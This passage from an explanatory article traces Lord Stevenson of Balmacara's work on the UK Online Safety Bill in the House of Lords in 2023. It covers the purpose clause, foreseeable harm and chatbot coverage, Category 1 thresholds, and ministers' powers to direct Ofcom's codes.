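# Lord Stevenson of Balmacara and the Online Safety Bill in the House of Lords, 2023

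## The bill in early 2023 and Stevenson's offer to the government

Wilf Stevenson, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, is a Labour life peer who spoke for his party on the Online Safety Bill in the House of Lords in 2023. The bill became law as the Online Safety Act on 26 October that year. It put safety duties on social networks, search engines and pornography sites, and made Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, responsible for enforcing them. Before the act, most of these services faced no British regulation of user safety, apart from a limited regime for video-sharing platforms.

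Stevenson already knew the bill well when it reached the Lords. In 2021 he sat on the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, the group of MPs and peers that examined the draft, and its *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) lists him among the members present that September. The committee heard more than 50 witnesses and received over 200 written submissions. He had also served on the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, and he called himself a veteran of the Digital Economy Act 2017, with the scars to show for it. Peers who had worked on that act had seen Parliament pass Part 3, which would have made commercial pornography sites keep children out, but ministers never brought it fully into force and announced in October 2019 that they would repeal it.

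Labour recalled him to its front bench for this bill. He called himself a very junior, acting frontbencher, although a Labour website described him as a shadow minister that January.

### How the bill worked when it reached the Lords

The government had published a Green Paper in October 2017, a White Paper in April 2019 and a draft bill in May 2021. The Commons passed the bill on 17 January 2023 and sent it to the Lords the next day. Most of the bill's duties fell on search engines and on "user-to-user services", where people can encounter what other users post or share. The *Online Safety Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Home Office, describe a scheme in which a provider assesses the risks on its service, then takes proportionate measures against them.

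For illegal content, the scheme covered every regulated service. A social network had to assess how likely its users were to encounter illegal material, whether anyone could use the service to commit one of a list of priority offences, and how severe any resulting harm could be. It had to repeat this assessment before making any significant change to its design or operation. It then had to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content, such as terrorist material or child sexual abuse, and to take down any illegal content swiftly once it knew of it. What was proportionate depended on the assessment's findings and the provider's size and capacity, so a small forum with few risks had to do less than a large network with many.

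Services that children were likely to use had a second set of duties, covering material that was legal but harmful to children. They had to assess the risks to children in different age groups, including the risks from algorithms and from features that automatically feed content to users. They had to prevent children of any age from encountering "primary priority content", the most serious class, and to protect at-risk age groups from other harmful content. The bill left the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible for the law, to define primary priority content in regulations.

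Much of the practical detail was to come from Ofcom's codes of practice, which would recommend measures for providers to take. The law would treat a provider that followed a code as having complied with the relevant duty. A provider could protect its users in some other way, but it had to keep a written record of how its alternative met the duty. Because the codes had this legal effect, peers cared a great deal about the minister's power to direct Ofcom to change them. Most of the safety duties would not apply until the first code on the subject was in force. Ofcom could fine companies that breached their duties up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and could ask a court to disrupt a company's business in the UK.

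The bill also sorted services into categories. Category 1 was for user-to-user services that met thresholds set in regulations, and ministers intended it for the largest platforms. Category 1 services had extra duties, including duties on fraudulent advertising and the protection of journalism. Category 2A covered large search engines, and Category 2B covered other user-to-user platforms above a size threshold. Carnegie UK's *The Online Safety Bill*, a summary by a charitable foundation whose trustee had given evidence to the Joint Committee, recorded significant concern that small but risky platforms would escape the extra duties.

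The largest change in the Commons was the removal of duties on Category 1 services to address some kinds of lawful content thought to harm adults, known as "legal but harmful" content. The government announced this in a November 2022 press release, *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*. It argued that the duties might push companies into removing lawful speech to avoid penalties and might give future governments influence over what people could say online. Carnegie UK thought the duties were milder than that argument implied, because in effect they required companies to be open about their policies but not to remove anything.

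Ministers called the replacement a "triple shield". Platforms must remove illegal content. Category 1 services must enforce their own terms of service, and may take down posts or ban users only where those terms or the law allow it. They must also offer adults tools to filter out certain lawful material, such as content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or that is abusive about race, religion or sex.

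Two weaknesses drew most of the criticism. The filtering tools would work only for people who turned them on, and at a hearing on 25 January 2023 members of the Communications and Digital Committee objected that vulnerable adults might not know how to do so, or might be in no state to. The technology minister Paul Scully answered that hiding such content by default would stop people from exploring what they wanted to explore, according to the law firm DLA Piper's account of the hearing, *Online Safety Bill arrives at the House of Lords* (2023). The second weakness was that companies would remain free to set any terms of service they liked, as the government accepted in its own announcement, so a platform could reduce its obligations by promising less. The change also removed the assessment of risks to adults, which might have helped Ofcom notice a platform doing this.

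### The stages of the bill and the peers who shaped it

UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill completes passage through parliament* (2023) describes each stage of the bill in the Lords. At second reading, on 1 February, peers debated the main issues and signalled where they would want changes. In committee, over ten days from 19 April to 22 June, they went through the text line by line. At report, over five days from 6 to 19 July, they returned to the points still in dispute and voted on some of them. Third reading, on 6 September, was for tidying up the bill. In the last stage, known as ping-pong, each House considers the other's changes until both agree on a text. The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 12 September, and on 19 September the Lords accepted without a vote the Commons' reasons for disagreeing with some of them.

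Peers in these debates often argue for an amendment at length, hear the minister's reply and then withdraw it, which seldom means they have given up. Many amendments in committee are "probing", meant to make the government explain itself on the record. In one example, listed in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, a committee amendment list, Stevenson gave notice that he would oppose an entire clause, on news publishers, in order "to probe" why ministers had not chosen a single broad duty on Category 1 services to protect freedom of expression. Withdrawing also has a tactical advantage, because a peer who forces a vote in committee and loses cannot normally reopen the matter at report, whereas one who withdraws can negotiate for some weeks and return with a better draft. UK Parliament's account records several votes at report and none in committee.

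Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, a Conservative and a junior minister at the culture department, was in charge of the bill. Baroness Merron opened for Labour at second reading, and Lord Clement-Jones led for the Liberal Democrats. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a member without a party), chaired the 5Rights Foundation and had campaigned for years on children's safety online. She and Clement-Jones had served with Stevenson on the Joint Committee.

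Three Conservatives were also important because their support could make an opposition amendment cross-party. Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired the Communications and Digital Committee. Baroness Morgan of Cotes, a former Culture Secretary, wanted an Ofcom code on violence against women and girls. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a former chief executive of the telecoms company TalkTalk, had told ministers at the January hearing that she was struggling to see why ministers needed to direct Ofcom on economic grounds.

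### What Stevenson wanted, and what he offered

Two days before second reading Stevenson set out Labour's priorities in an article on a Labour website. Peers, wrote Stevenson, in *Regime change*, would concentrate on these aims:

- a more independent Ofcom
- a statutory duty on Ofcom and other digital regulators to cooperate
- a role for Parliament in approving codes of practice
- wider provisions against online fraud
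- an ombudsman service for online safety
- action on misinformation and disinformation that still protected journalism in the public interest

Most of these aims concern institutional questions of who supervises the regulator, who approves its codes and where a user can take a complaint. The article discusses children, citing Molly Russell, who took her own life after platforms had bombarded her with material about depression, self-harm and suicide. But its list has no separate aim on children's safety. Kidron was about to announce her own amendments on that subject.

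Stevenson also wrote in the article that the bill could become law before the summer if ministers accepted these concerns, but warned that the next Labour government would introduce its own measures if they resisted sensible changes. He called the bill a skeleton whose details would arrive later in regulations and codes, and noted that Ofcom's timetable already ran to 2025.

The tone on 1 February was warmer. The debate began just before five in the afternoon and, by Clement-Jones's count, had 66 speakers. Stevenson rose at 22:12 to close for Labour and apologised for missing part of the debate, as he had been out of the chamber after deciding to tear up his speech. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill Debate* reproduces the speech he gave instead. One reason he gave for the change was that Clement-Jones, who spoke just before him, had an almost identical list and would make all his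 points better. The detailed programme on record that night is therefore that of Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, who asked, among other things, for limits on the Secretary of State's powers, for filtering tools that are on by default, for the harms to children to be named in the bill, and for coroners to have access to the accounts of children who have died. He left the subject of the ombudsman to Stevenson, who did not mention it.

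Stevenson kept one passage from the speech he had abandoned, the opening of the Joint Committee's report. He said that self-regulation had failed. The companies' business models rest on harvesting data and selling finely targeted advertising, and algorithms that the public cannot see determine what each person encounters. Where a company values attention at any cost, its system can end up amplifying falsehood over truth and "the harmful over the benign". Among the harms he listed were mass murder in Myanmar, unvaccinated Covid patients in intensive care, the insurrection at the US Capitol, and teenagers led towards material on self-harm and suicide. *Big tech has failed its chance to self-regulate* (2021), UK Parliament's summary of the committee's findings, uses nearly the same wording. On this argument, the fault lies in how services are built and paid for, and harmful posts are the result.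 Kidron had made the same case some hours earlier, when she asked the House to look past content to the power of algorithms.

He also discarded the speech because of how much agreement he had heard. He thought that no party was using the bill against another and that it needed only "a little work and a bit of polishing". So he proposed that the parties meet quickly, identify the changes they could all support, and settle as much as possible by report stage with few votes. He admitted that he could think of no precedent outside wartime, but said that Parliament was at war with "these people who are trying to run our lives". He said that matters that would not fit could wait for later legislation.

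He went further and said he could not think of any issue, in that debate or in the years of discussion before it, that Labour "would push to ping-pong". An opposition in the Lords gets much of its leverage from the prospect of defeating the government at report and then insisting on the change after the Commons has rejected it. Playing that down on the first day was generous and perhaps rash. But Stevenson was describing how things looked to him and did not quite make a promise. He said he was assuming ministers would cooperate and accept "one or two quite sensible compromises". He also could not speak for the other benches. Kidron had told the House that same evening that her amendments on children were not probing ones, and Morgan had already promised to support her on age verification.

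Parkinson replied at once, calling the offer "very generous and public-spirited", according to the official record republished on the website Parallel Parliament. He said he hoped to proceed by collaboration, cooperation "and, on occasion, compromise", and promised to write to peers and arrange a series of meetings on particular themes before committee stage began.

He had accepted a way of working but conceded little on policy. In his opening speech he had said that ministers were "presently unconvinced" by the ombudsman. In his reply he rejected the criticism that adults would be less safe without the old risk assessment, arguing that the largest platforms would now have to enforce all their terms, including those on subjects that no official list would have covered. The government had already committed to the amendments he promised that day before Stevenson spoke. They included criminal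 liability for senior managers who connive at serious risks to children, and a duty on Category 1 companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

The meetings took place, and officials gave peers technical briefings on the bill during the eleven weeks between second reading and the first day in committee. Peers began drafting amendments before the briefings. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), the official list of the bill's papers, dates the first sheet of Lords amendments to 2 February, the day after second reading. Stevenson moved the first amendment when committee opened on 19 April. In his reply, Parkinson thanked him for his constructive approach and for answering the recall to the front bench "in order to see the job through" (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Bill*).

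## The purpose clause and the question of which risks count

On 19 April 2023, Stevenson moved the first amendment in committee, which would have put a clause headed "Purposes of Act" near the front of the bill. UK Parliament's first list of committee amendments shows three other signatories: Clement-Jones, Kidron and Lord Gilbert of Panteg, a Conservative who had chaired the Communications and Digital Committee. All four had sat on the Joint Committee, which had recommended such a statement in its report. Stevenson reminded the minister that this was one of the few recommendations still missing from the bill.

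The first part of the clause gave the law seven purposes, including a higher level of protection for children than for adults, services that are safe by design, and freedom of expression within the law. The second part required the Secretary of State and Ofcom to have regard to those purposes whenever they used their powers.

Stevenson complained that nobody could tell from reading the bill what it was for. Its long title mentioned only the regulation of "certain internet services" by Ofcom, offences and "connected purposes". Speaking partly for Gilbert, who had a hospital appointment that day, he said that repeated revision had made a complex bill even harder to follow, and that its detailed provisions did not include principles that ministers called fundamental. He gave the example that the law concerns "the systems that deliver the content but not the content itself". Under a law about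 content, the regulator's main question is whether a company took down a particular post, whereas under a law about systems, Ofcom should also ask why the company's software recommended that post to a thirteen-year-old and how many similar posts followed.

Stevenson expected ministers to answer that all this was already in the bill. He agreed, but said it was scattered, with most of the substance in a schedule of limited application. He also called it a fair point that an overall objective might confuse matters, but argued that without one, Parliament and the public would have no standard for judging whether the law had worked.

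Most peers who spoke supported him. Harding, citing her years in business, said that staff make many small decisions a day and can make them fit the law only if they understand its purpose. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former government lawyer, pointed out that the government's own Illegal Migration Bill opened with a statement of purpose, though it was only 59 pages long and this bill was 247. Stowell liked the principle but would have kept only the seventh purpose, on transparency and accountability. She also noted that the Joint Committee had written its list as objectives for Ofcom, whereas Stevenson had made them purposes of the whole law.

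### Parkinson's refusal and the government's own clause

The government had already rejected the idea in its response to the Joint Committee, which Clement-Jones read out. It agreed with every objective but said that basing Ofcom's regulation on them would give "unprecedented power to a regulator" and leave companies unsure of their obligations.

On 19 April, Parkinson rejected the purpose clause in a speech that Parallel Parliament's *Committee (1st Day)* (2023) reproduces in full. He argued that if an opening clause used terms that the rest of the bill did not, lawyers would argue about what the difference meant. Companies could then seek judicial review of Ofcom's decisions, which would delay the new regime and favour those with the most money for litigation. He added that Schedule 4 and Clause 82 already set objectives for the codes and for Ofcom. When Kidron asked which of the seven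 purposes were not purposes of the bill, he named one, public health. He said that making it a primary objective would broaden the bill too far, and that it would be very hard to prohibit false health claims among adults without also catching useful advice and legitimate debate.

But he had begun by reading out the government's account of the bill's main purposes, which closely resembled Stevenson's. Stevenson said that this one-pager, suitably edited, would fit quite well into the bill. He also suggested that the clause could be a statement by Parliament and government about what they were trying to do "rather than an instruction to Ofcom", because the difficulties arose from the instruction. He then withdrew the amendment.

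The two sides struck roughly that bargain. On 6 July, the first day of report, Parkinson moved government Amendment 1, an introductory clause that Stevenson, Kidron and Clement-Jones had signed. It became section 1 of the Act, and its wording is identical in UK Parliament's text of the Act, so there are only two texts to compare.

| Stevenson's Amendment 1, April 2023 | Government's Amendment 1, July 2023, and section 1 of the Act |
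|---|---|
| No single overall aim | The "general purpose" is to make regulated services safer for individuals in the UK |
| (a) Services comply with UK law and do not endanger public health or national security | Providers manage risks from illegal content and activity; no mention of public health or national security |
| (b) A higher level of protection for children than for adults | A higher "standard" of protection for children than for adults |
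| (c) Identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harm arising from the operation and design of services | Identify, mitigate and manage risks of harm from illegal content and activity, and from content and activity harmful to children |
| (d) Recognise and respond to the disproportionate harm to people with protected characteristics | The risks to be managed include those that particularly affect people "with a certain characteristic" |
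| (e) Safety by design as the "overarching principle" | Services are "safe by design", as one of several outcomes |
| (f) Safeguard freedom of expression within the law, and privacy | Users' rights to freedom of expression and privacy are protected |
| (g) Services operate with transparency and accountability on online safety | Transparency and accountability are provided in relation to the services |
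| The Secretary of State and Ofcom must have regard to the purposes | No such duty; the Act "confers new functions and powers" on Ofcom |

Stevenson lost most in the third purpose and in the last row. His third purpose attributed harm to the way a service is built and run. Section 1 attributes it to content and activity, and only afterwards adds that services should be safe by design. Parkinson said safety by design meant that a company had to keep risk down through its choice of features and how it built them. Clement-Jones took the clause as proof that the law was "more about activity and design" than about content. Someone who read section 1 without having heard the debate might not reach that conclusion.

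Section 1 has very little legal force of its own. It imposes no duty that Ofcom could enforce, and it is worded to leave the later sections unaffected. It describes the providers' duties "in broad terms" and twice uses the phrase "among other things" to show that its lists are incomplete. Parallel Parliament's *213 Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay debates involving the Department for Digital* records Parkinson telling the House that he had worked to avoid any adverse effect on how the rest of the bill would be interpreted. Stevenson accepted this. When the Conservative lawyer Lord Garnier hoped the new clause would help with malicious online comments about businesses, Stevenson replied that it did not have legal effect in the way Garnier would like. A court can still read section 1 as context, as it can any part of an Act. But Chakrabarti had given two good reasons for a purpose clause, that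 it makes a law easier to approach and that it guides interpretation, and ministers had agreed mainly to the first.

### Foreseeable harm and AI products

Stevenson had singled out "reasonably foreseeable harm" as the most important phrase in his amendment. It had featured heavily in the 2019 White Paper, and he regretted its absence from the bill. He thought removing the "legal but harmful" duties had made the gap worse, because the wide-ranging risk assessment had gone with them. Ofcom and the companies would be working from a list of known harms, and he did not see how they would spot a new one before it reached children.

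He used artificial intelligence as his example. In a written answer to him on 8 February, the government had confirmed that the bill would cover AI products within a user-to-user or search service. This left open which harms the providers of those services would have to look for. A company might be covered by the law and still have no duty to consider a danger to adults that nobody had yet listed. He said the "sudden recent explosion of AI products" showed why the law needed a more general test.

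He returned to the point on 6 July, when the government proposed amendments to keep the bill up to date with AI. They applied only to Part 5, which deals with pornography that providers publish themselves. Stevenson asked why ministers had not extended them to Part 3, which contains the duties on social networks and search engines, if the aim was to future-proof the law.

Later that month Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, a crossbencher, proposed that Ofcom report on harmful behaviour facilitated by new technologies. Parkinson replied that Ofcom could already gather information and look for emerging risks, and would have to review regularly which kinds of content were harming children. He added that its research into users' experience was likely to cover AI-generated material. These provisions partly address Stevenson's concern because they give Ofcom ways to notice a new harm, but they do not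 oblige a company to act on one that falls outside the existing duties.

Finlay raised a second gap in the same debate when she asked about material that a machine generates without any user involved. Parkinson answered that, except for pornography, the bill did not regulate what a provider publishes on its own service, because the provider is already liable for it under other law. He promised her a fuller explanation in writing.

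Chatbots have since made that exchange look important. Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output or their own bots with other users, or if it searches several websites or databases. A tool that can generate pornography may also have to check its users' ages. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does none of these things falls outside the duties, even if the harm is foreseeable. In February 2026 the government announced that it would legislate to apply the illegal content duties to all chatbot providers. That change would cover unlawful output, whereas Stevenson's test would also have covered lawful conversation that a company could reasonably expect to hurt someone.

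### Terms of service

Clause 8 required a provider to assess how the "design and operation" of its service affected the risk from illegal content, and gave examples such as its business model and governance. Stevenson wanted to add "terms of service" to these examples through Amendment 16, and his Amendment 21 did the same for the assessment of risks to children. He also signed Kidron's broader rewrite of the children's assessment, which included the phrase.

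The small change addressed a weakness in the triple shield, which relied on companies enforcing whatever rules they had chosen to set. If terms of service counted as part of a service's design, a provider would have to consider whether its own rules made users less safe, rather than simply using them as the standard for judging everything else.

Ministers did not put the words into the Act. Instead, in July Parkinson brought forward amendments that let Ofcom require the largest services to publish how they formulate and develop their terms of service, and what the terms cover. He thanked Stevenson for his engagement on the subject. Publication lets outsiders see when a platform weakens its rules, but it does not stop the platform. Stevenson made this point that month in a debate on adults' filtering tools. He thought Ofcom would eventually need some power to set minimum standards for terms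 of service, since so much now depended on them. "However, we will leave it as it is," he added, since it was better than before.

### The free speech objection and Amendment 48

A small group of peers thought the bill already went much too far. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, said at second reading that he felt he had wandered into a conference of medieval clerics discussing the harmful effects of moveable type. In an article for *The Parliament Politics* that February, he proposed a short Act making it a crime to show specified harmful content to children, with a jury deciding guilt. In his view, Parliament was instead giving broad powers of censorship to a regulator that answered to nobody, and leaving the first stage of enforcement to platforms using their own algorithms.

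Baroness Fox of Buckley, who sits without a party, argued against Amendment 1 itself. She said that "safety" was a slippery word and that people who dislike an opinion often claim it has harmed them. Companies would have to judge whether a post was criminal on "reasonable grounds to infer", which she considered an incredibly low bar. They would also have to enforce their own terms, even where those terms restricted speech far more than British law does. A bill meant to curb the large platforms could therefore give them more control over what people in Britain read. She also doubted the filters, because one that hides gruesome images of suicide from a teenager might hide the help the teenager is looking for.

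Clement-Jones replied on 6 July that the law dealt with systemic problems in social media and would not have the effect on speech that Moylan feared. That holds for measures such as changing a recommendation algorithm. It is less convincing for the duties to take down illegal posts and enforce terms of service, because a person or software has to assess what someone has written. Fox and Stevenson were both worried about companies' freedom to write their own terms, Fox because she expected them to forbid too much and Stevenson because he feared they would promise too little.

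Stevenson proposed his own scheme for protecting free expression, a term he insisted on when Clement-Jones once praised his amendments on "free speech". The bill required all services to have regard to free expression, and gave the largest platforms, known as Category 1 services, separate duties to protect news publishers, journalism and content of democratic importance. Stevenson's Amendment 48 would have placed one comprehensive duty on Category 1 services to protect the right to freedom of expression. UK Parliament's sixth list of committee amendments shows that he also gave notice that he would oppose Clauses 14, 15 and 18, on news publishers, journalistic content, and free expression and privacy. A single duty would have given an ordinary user's lawful post the same protection as a newspaper's article.

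Ministers kept their separate duties, which Parkinson had described when he answered Amendment 1. Every company would have to build in safeguards for free expression, and the largest would have extra duties towards journalism and democratic debate. Elsewhere, he justified the extra duties by the largest platforms' influence over public discussion. This explains why big platforms should have heavier duties, but not why a journalist should have stronger protection on them than anyone else.

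Stevenson's position on "legal but harmful" softened as the bill went on. In April he called the question "now resolved—or is it?" and doubted that turning 18 should settle what a person can safely see. By July he welcomed the government's compromise on the filtering tools, under which the largest services must ask every registered adult whether to switch them on. He did not try to bring the old duties back.

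### Size against risk

The remaining dispute was over which platforms should carry the Category 1 duties. Moylan's Amendment 9 would have exempted small and medium-sized firms from the law altogether, along with public-benefit services such as Wikipedia. Citing the government's own assessment, he said the bill would affect between 20,000 and 25,000 businesses, about four-fifths of them small or very small, and that only about 120 of those were high-risk (Parallel Parliament, *All 17 Lord Moylan contributions to the Online Safety Act 2023*). Parkinson refused the exemption, arguing that many smaller services host illegal content and endanger children.

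He would not apply that reasoning to Category 1 when other peers asked him to. In late May, the House debated Morgan's Amendment 192 and a companion amendment from the Labour peer Lord Griffiths of Burry Port. Both would have allowed a service to be placed in Category 1 because of the risk it posed, however many users it had. Their supporters had in mind sites that discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Clement-Jones recalled evidence to the Joint Committee that material from small services spreads to large ones.

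Stevenson's own Amendment 194 would have allowed Ofcom to place a service in a category provisionally, as soon as it seemed likely to meet the threshold. The duties would then have applied while Ofcom completed its assessment, a period in which a new platform can gain millions of users.

Parkinson answered that provisional categories would impose duties without due process and leave businesses in continuous uncertainty. The bill already required Ofcom to publish a list of companies approaching the Category 1 thresholds, which he thought would limit any delay. He told Morgan that, with the "legal but harmful" provisions removed, the government no longer defined which lawful content was harmful to adults, so it could not rank services by how much such content they carried. He also feared that extra duties would distract small firms from illegal content and child safety.

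Before Parkinson sat down, Stevenson asked him whether this meant that a company riskier than some in Category 1 would escape the extra duties because it was too small. Parkinson replied that the government had made its assessment of risk, that illegal content and harm to children came first, and that adults would make their own choices about the rest. The argument about size therefore depended on the earlier argument about whether the law should treat lawful material as a risk to adults at all.

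On 6 July, according to Parallel Parliament, peers spent part of the day asking why Wikipedia, which does not push material at its readers, should face rules written for companies that do. Stevenson, by then somewhat impatient, made the general case, telling the minister that "we have to look at the risks it causes" and that asking only about a service's size and reach would not be enough.

Morgan brought the issue to a vote on 19 July, and the Lords backed her against the government. Her Amendment 245 replaced "and" with "or" in the schedule on thresholds, so that a minister could put a service in Category 1 for its functionalities even if it didn't have a large number of users. In September the Commons tidied the drafting but kept the substance, and the Act now allows a threshold based on either functionalities or user numbers.

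The change gave ministers a power but did not oblige them to use it, and so far they have not. Under the threshold regulations of 2025, which followed Ofcom's advice, a service enters Category 1 if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users and a system that recommends content. A service also qualifies if it has more than 7 million monthly UK users, a recommender system and a feature for forwarding or sharing posts. A suicide forum with a few thousand members meets neither test, although it still has duties on illegal content and, if children are likely to use it, on child safety. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, feared that the second test would include Wikipedia and challenged the regulations in the High Court. It lost in August 2025, before Ofcom had decided which services to put in Category 1. Ofcom had planned to publish its register of categorised services that summer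 but delayed it to 2026 because of the case.

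## Ofcom's independence, Parliament's scrutiny and users' complaints

The bill left many decisions to ministers, including the Category 1 thresholds. It also let them intervene in work it gave to Ofcom, above all the drafting of codes of practice. A minister who could rewrite a code could change what platforms had to do without a new Act.

### How a code reached Parliament

As the bill stood in committee, Clauses 38 to 40 took a code through these steps:

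1. Ofcom consulted on the code, drafted it and sent it to the Secretary of State.
2. The Secretary of State either laid the draft before Parliament or directed Ofcom to change it. The minister could do this for reasons of "public policy" or, with codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse, for national security or public safety.
3. After a direction, Ofcom had to revise the draft and return it with a document explaining the changes. The minister could then issue another direction, and another after that.
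4. Once satisfied, the minister laid the draft before Parliament. A code that no minister had altered would go ahead unless either House voted against it within 40 days, which is known as the negative procedure. A code altered for reasons of public policy needed a vote in favour from both Houses, the affirmative procedure.

Three further clauses let ministers influence Ofcom's work more generally. Clause 153 allowed the Secretary of State to set out the government's strategic priorities for online safety. Clause 157 allowed the Secretary of State to issue guidance on how Ofcom should use its powers, and Ofcom had to have regard to it. Clause 156 applied in "special circumstances", meaning a threat to public health, public safety or national security. The Secretary of State could then direct Ofcom's work on media literacy, which aims to help people judge what they see online, and direct Ofcom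 to make companies state publicly how they were responding to the threat.

Carnegie UK (2023) objected in a briefing for peers that Clause 156 gave ministers something like emergency powers without limiting them to emergencies, and that ministers could use the clause to target individual companies. Maeve Walsh, an associate at the foundation, told PoliticsHome that the government had been asked for a year why it needed its powers over Ofcom and had not yet answered convincingly.

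### The case for letters instead of directions

Stevenson opened the debate on these powers on 23 May with Amendment 110, which Clement-Jones had also signed. It would have rewritten most of Clause 38 and required the Secretary of State to confirm receipt of each draft code and lay it before Parliament. Before making regulations to give the code effect, the minister would have had to consult the devolved governments and assess the likely impact on human rights, freedom of expression, employment, children and vulnerable adults. A select committee would also have had to examine and report on the code. The minister could have proceeded only after the House had debated that report, or after six weeks without a debate.

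Amendment 110 still allowed for ministerial directions. Stevenson addressed those in Amendment 119, listed under his name alone in UK Parliament's eighth list of committee amendments. It would have replaced Clause 39 with a power for ministers to write to Ofcom with their observations on a code. Ministers would have to publish the letter within a week. Ofcom would have to consider it and publish an account of how it had done so, but could still disagree. Stevenson also wanted to delete Clauses 153, 156 and 157.

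His main argument was that a minister should have no more control over the regulator of social media than over the regulator of television. Ofcom already regulated broadcasting, where ministers had no equivalent powers, and nobody regulated the press in that way either. In April 2022 the UK had signed a Council of Europe statement that the governance of media and communications should be independent and impartial, and he asked Parkinson to confirm that the government stood by it. Two Lords committees had called on ministers to remove or amend clauses in this part of the bill, and a third had noted the concerns.

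He was less consistent about whether any power of direction should remain. In one speech he said that Ofcom should be free from direction "except in exceptional circumstances", and a few sentences later that the Secretary of State should not be able to direct it at all. By the end of the debate he accepted that ministers needed to be able to give directions "in cases of national security et cetera", but said the "et cetera" worried him. That left room for a compromise in which the bill listed the permitted reasons for a direction.

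Stowell tabled a similar set of amendments with her committee's backing, and Stevenson signed the main ones, on Clauses 39 and 40. These too would have replaced directions with letters, and they would have limited the minister and Ofcom to two exchanges on any one code. Both Houses would have had to approve any code on which the minister had intervened. Stowell's Amendment 257 would have removed the general power to issue guidance. According to Parallel Parliament, she argued that the bill was meant to make large technology firms answer to the public, and that a regulator that seemed to take orders from ministers would have less authority over those firms.

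Stowell and Stevenson disagreed on two matters. She wanted to keep Clause 156, so that ministers would still have something to use in an emergency. She also thought the committee stages in his amendments were too cumbersome and likely to cause delay.

Parkinson defended the powers by saying they would let ministers contribute knowledge that Ofcom lacked. The government was responsible for economic policy, for instance, and might have information showing that a code would disproportionately damage people's livelihoods. He wanted to keep the negative procedure for the terrorism and child abuse codes because they might need changing quickly. Guidance did not bind Ofcom, and he thought the government needed a way to clarify the law's purpose as technology changed. For the statement of priorities he cited precedents in telecoms, radio spectrum and postal services. None of those concerns what people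 may say or see, so citing them did not answer Stevenson's point about broadcasting.

At report stage, Lord Moylan defended the Secretary of State's power to direct Ofcom. He argued that, of the two, voters could hold only the minister to account, and that limiting directions gave still more power to an unaccountable regulator. He asked whom the public would complain to if Ofcom's decisions forced Wikipedia to close some of its smaller language editions. Harding replied that Parliament does not ask ministers to take every technical decision about health and safety in the physical world. Moylan's concern about accountability was reasonable, but private directions would have done little to address it. Under Stevenson's scheme, an elected minister could still have objected to a code, and the public could have read both the objection and Ofcom's response.

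Stevenson welcomed the change of tone in Parkinson's reply on 23 May but said the minister had then "systematically and rather depressingly" shut off almost everything Stevenson had hoped to discuss. Stevenson had warned at the start that he would return to the subject at report stage if the government did not change its position.

### What changed on 12 July

The government did move. On 12 July Parkinson brought forward a group of amendments to Clause 39, and UK Parliament's report-stage list shows Stevenson's name beneath his on the central one, Amendment 134. Together they removed "public policy" as a reason for a direction and put specific grounds in its place:

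- For any code, a minister may direct a change to comply with an international obligation of the UK.
- For most codes, the minister may also do so for "exceptional reasons" relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government.
- For codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse, the grounds are much the same, but reasons of national security or public safety need not be exceptional.

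Ministers had earlier proposed to include economic policy and the burden on business among the grounds for directing Ofcom. Parkinson dropped both. Harding was relieved, as she thought no Secretary of State should have to trade off safety against growth. The affirmative procedure would now apply after any direction, except one on a terrorism or child abuse code for reasons of security or public safety.

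Kidron noted that the reference to foreign governments might bring back the economic grounds. Many of the companies are American, and she told the House that more than one peer had heard American objections to making senior managers liable. She asked Parkinson to state the limits of the foreign governments ground, and Parallel Parliament records no direct answer from him in the debate.

Amendment 138 required ministers to publish a direction unless they thought publication would harm national security, public safety or foreign relations. Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat who had dealt with governments' demands while working for a platform, pointed out that these were nearly the same as the grounds for giving a direction, so ministers might never publish one. He asked for an example of a direction that would be exceptional but safe to publish, and Parkinson said he could not think of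 a concrete one that afternoon.

Stowell had drafted a remedy in Amendments 139 and 140, which Stevenson had signed. Ministers would have to tell Parliament that they had given a direction and roughly what it concerned, even when they kept the text secret. Parkinson accepted these in substance and promised to tidy up the wording for third reading. He refused her Amendments 144 and 145, which would have limited ministers to the fewest directions needed to achieve their original aim. He argued that a minister would need exceptional reasons for each direction, so endless exchanges were very unlikely. Stowell was not persuaded, because she thought this test mattered when a minister first intervened but did little to limit later directions.

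The powers over priorities, guidance and media literacy all stayed in the bill. Clement-Jones noted that the government had accepted four of the five recommendations from the Lords committee on delegated powers, and that the one it rejected concerned the guidance power. He then repeated Stevenson's question from May, asking the minister, Parkinson, why the government should have these powers over social media and not over broadcasting. Parkinson said he would reflect and write to him.

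As of 2026, no minister appears to have directed Ofcom to change a code. The first codes on illegal content went before Parliament in December 2024 and those on children's safety in April 2025, both without a direction. Ministers have to tell Parliament even about a secret direction, so the absence of any announcement is fairly good evidence that none was given. Ofcom may still draft more cautiously because the power exists.

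The Labour government elected in 2024 used one of the other powers in 2025 to issue a statement of strategic priorities for Ofcom. Stevenson had tried to delete that power. The statement's first priority was safety by design, which he had wanted as the law's overarching principle.

### The Grimstone rule and the Parkinson rule

Stevenson was also concerned about how Parliament would handle the regulations and codes it received. Parliament cannot normally amend regulations and very rarely rejects them. Amendment 290 would have required a select committee to examine a draft of any regulations under the bill and report to its House before a minister could make them. Stevenson described this as grafting the committees' expertise onto procedures that had often amounted to "rubber-stamping". He conceded that it was a major step and might slow things down, and suggested introducing it gradually.

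He took the idea from the "Grimstone rule", named after Lord Grimstone of Boscobel, a trade minister. In 2021 Grimstone assured the Lords that if a select committee asked for a debate on a new trade agreement, the government would try to find time for it before ratification. The rule was only a ministerial assurance, whereas Amendment 290 would have bound every future Secretary of State by law.

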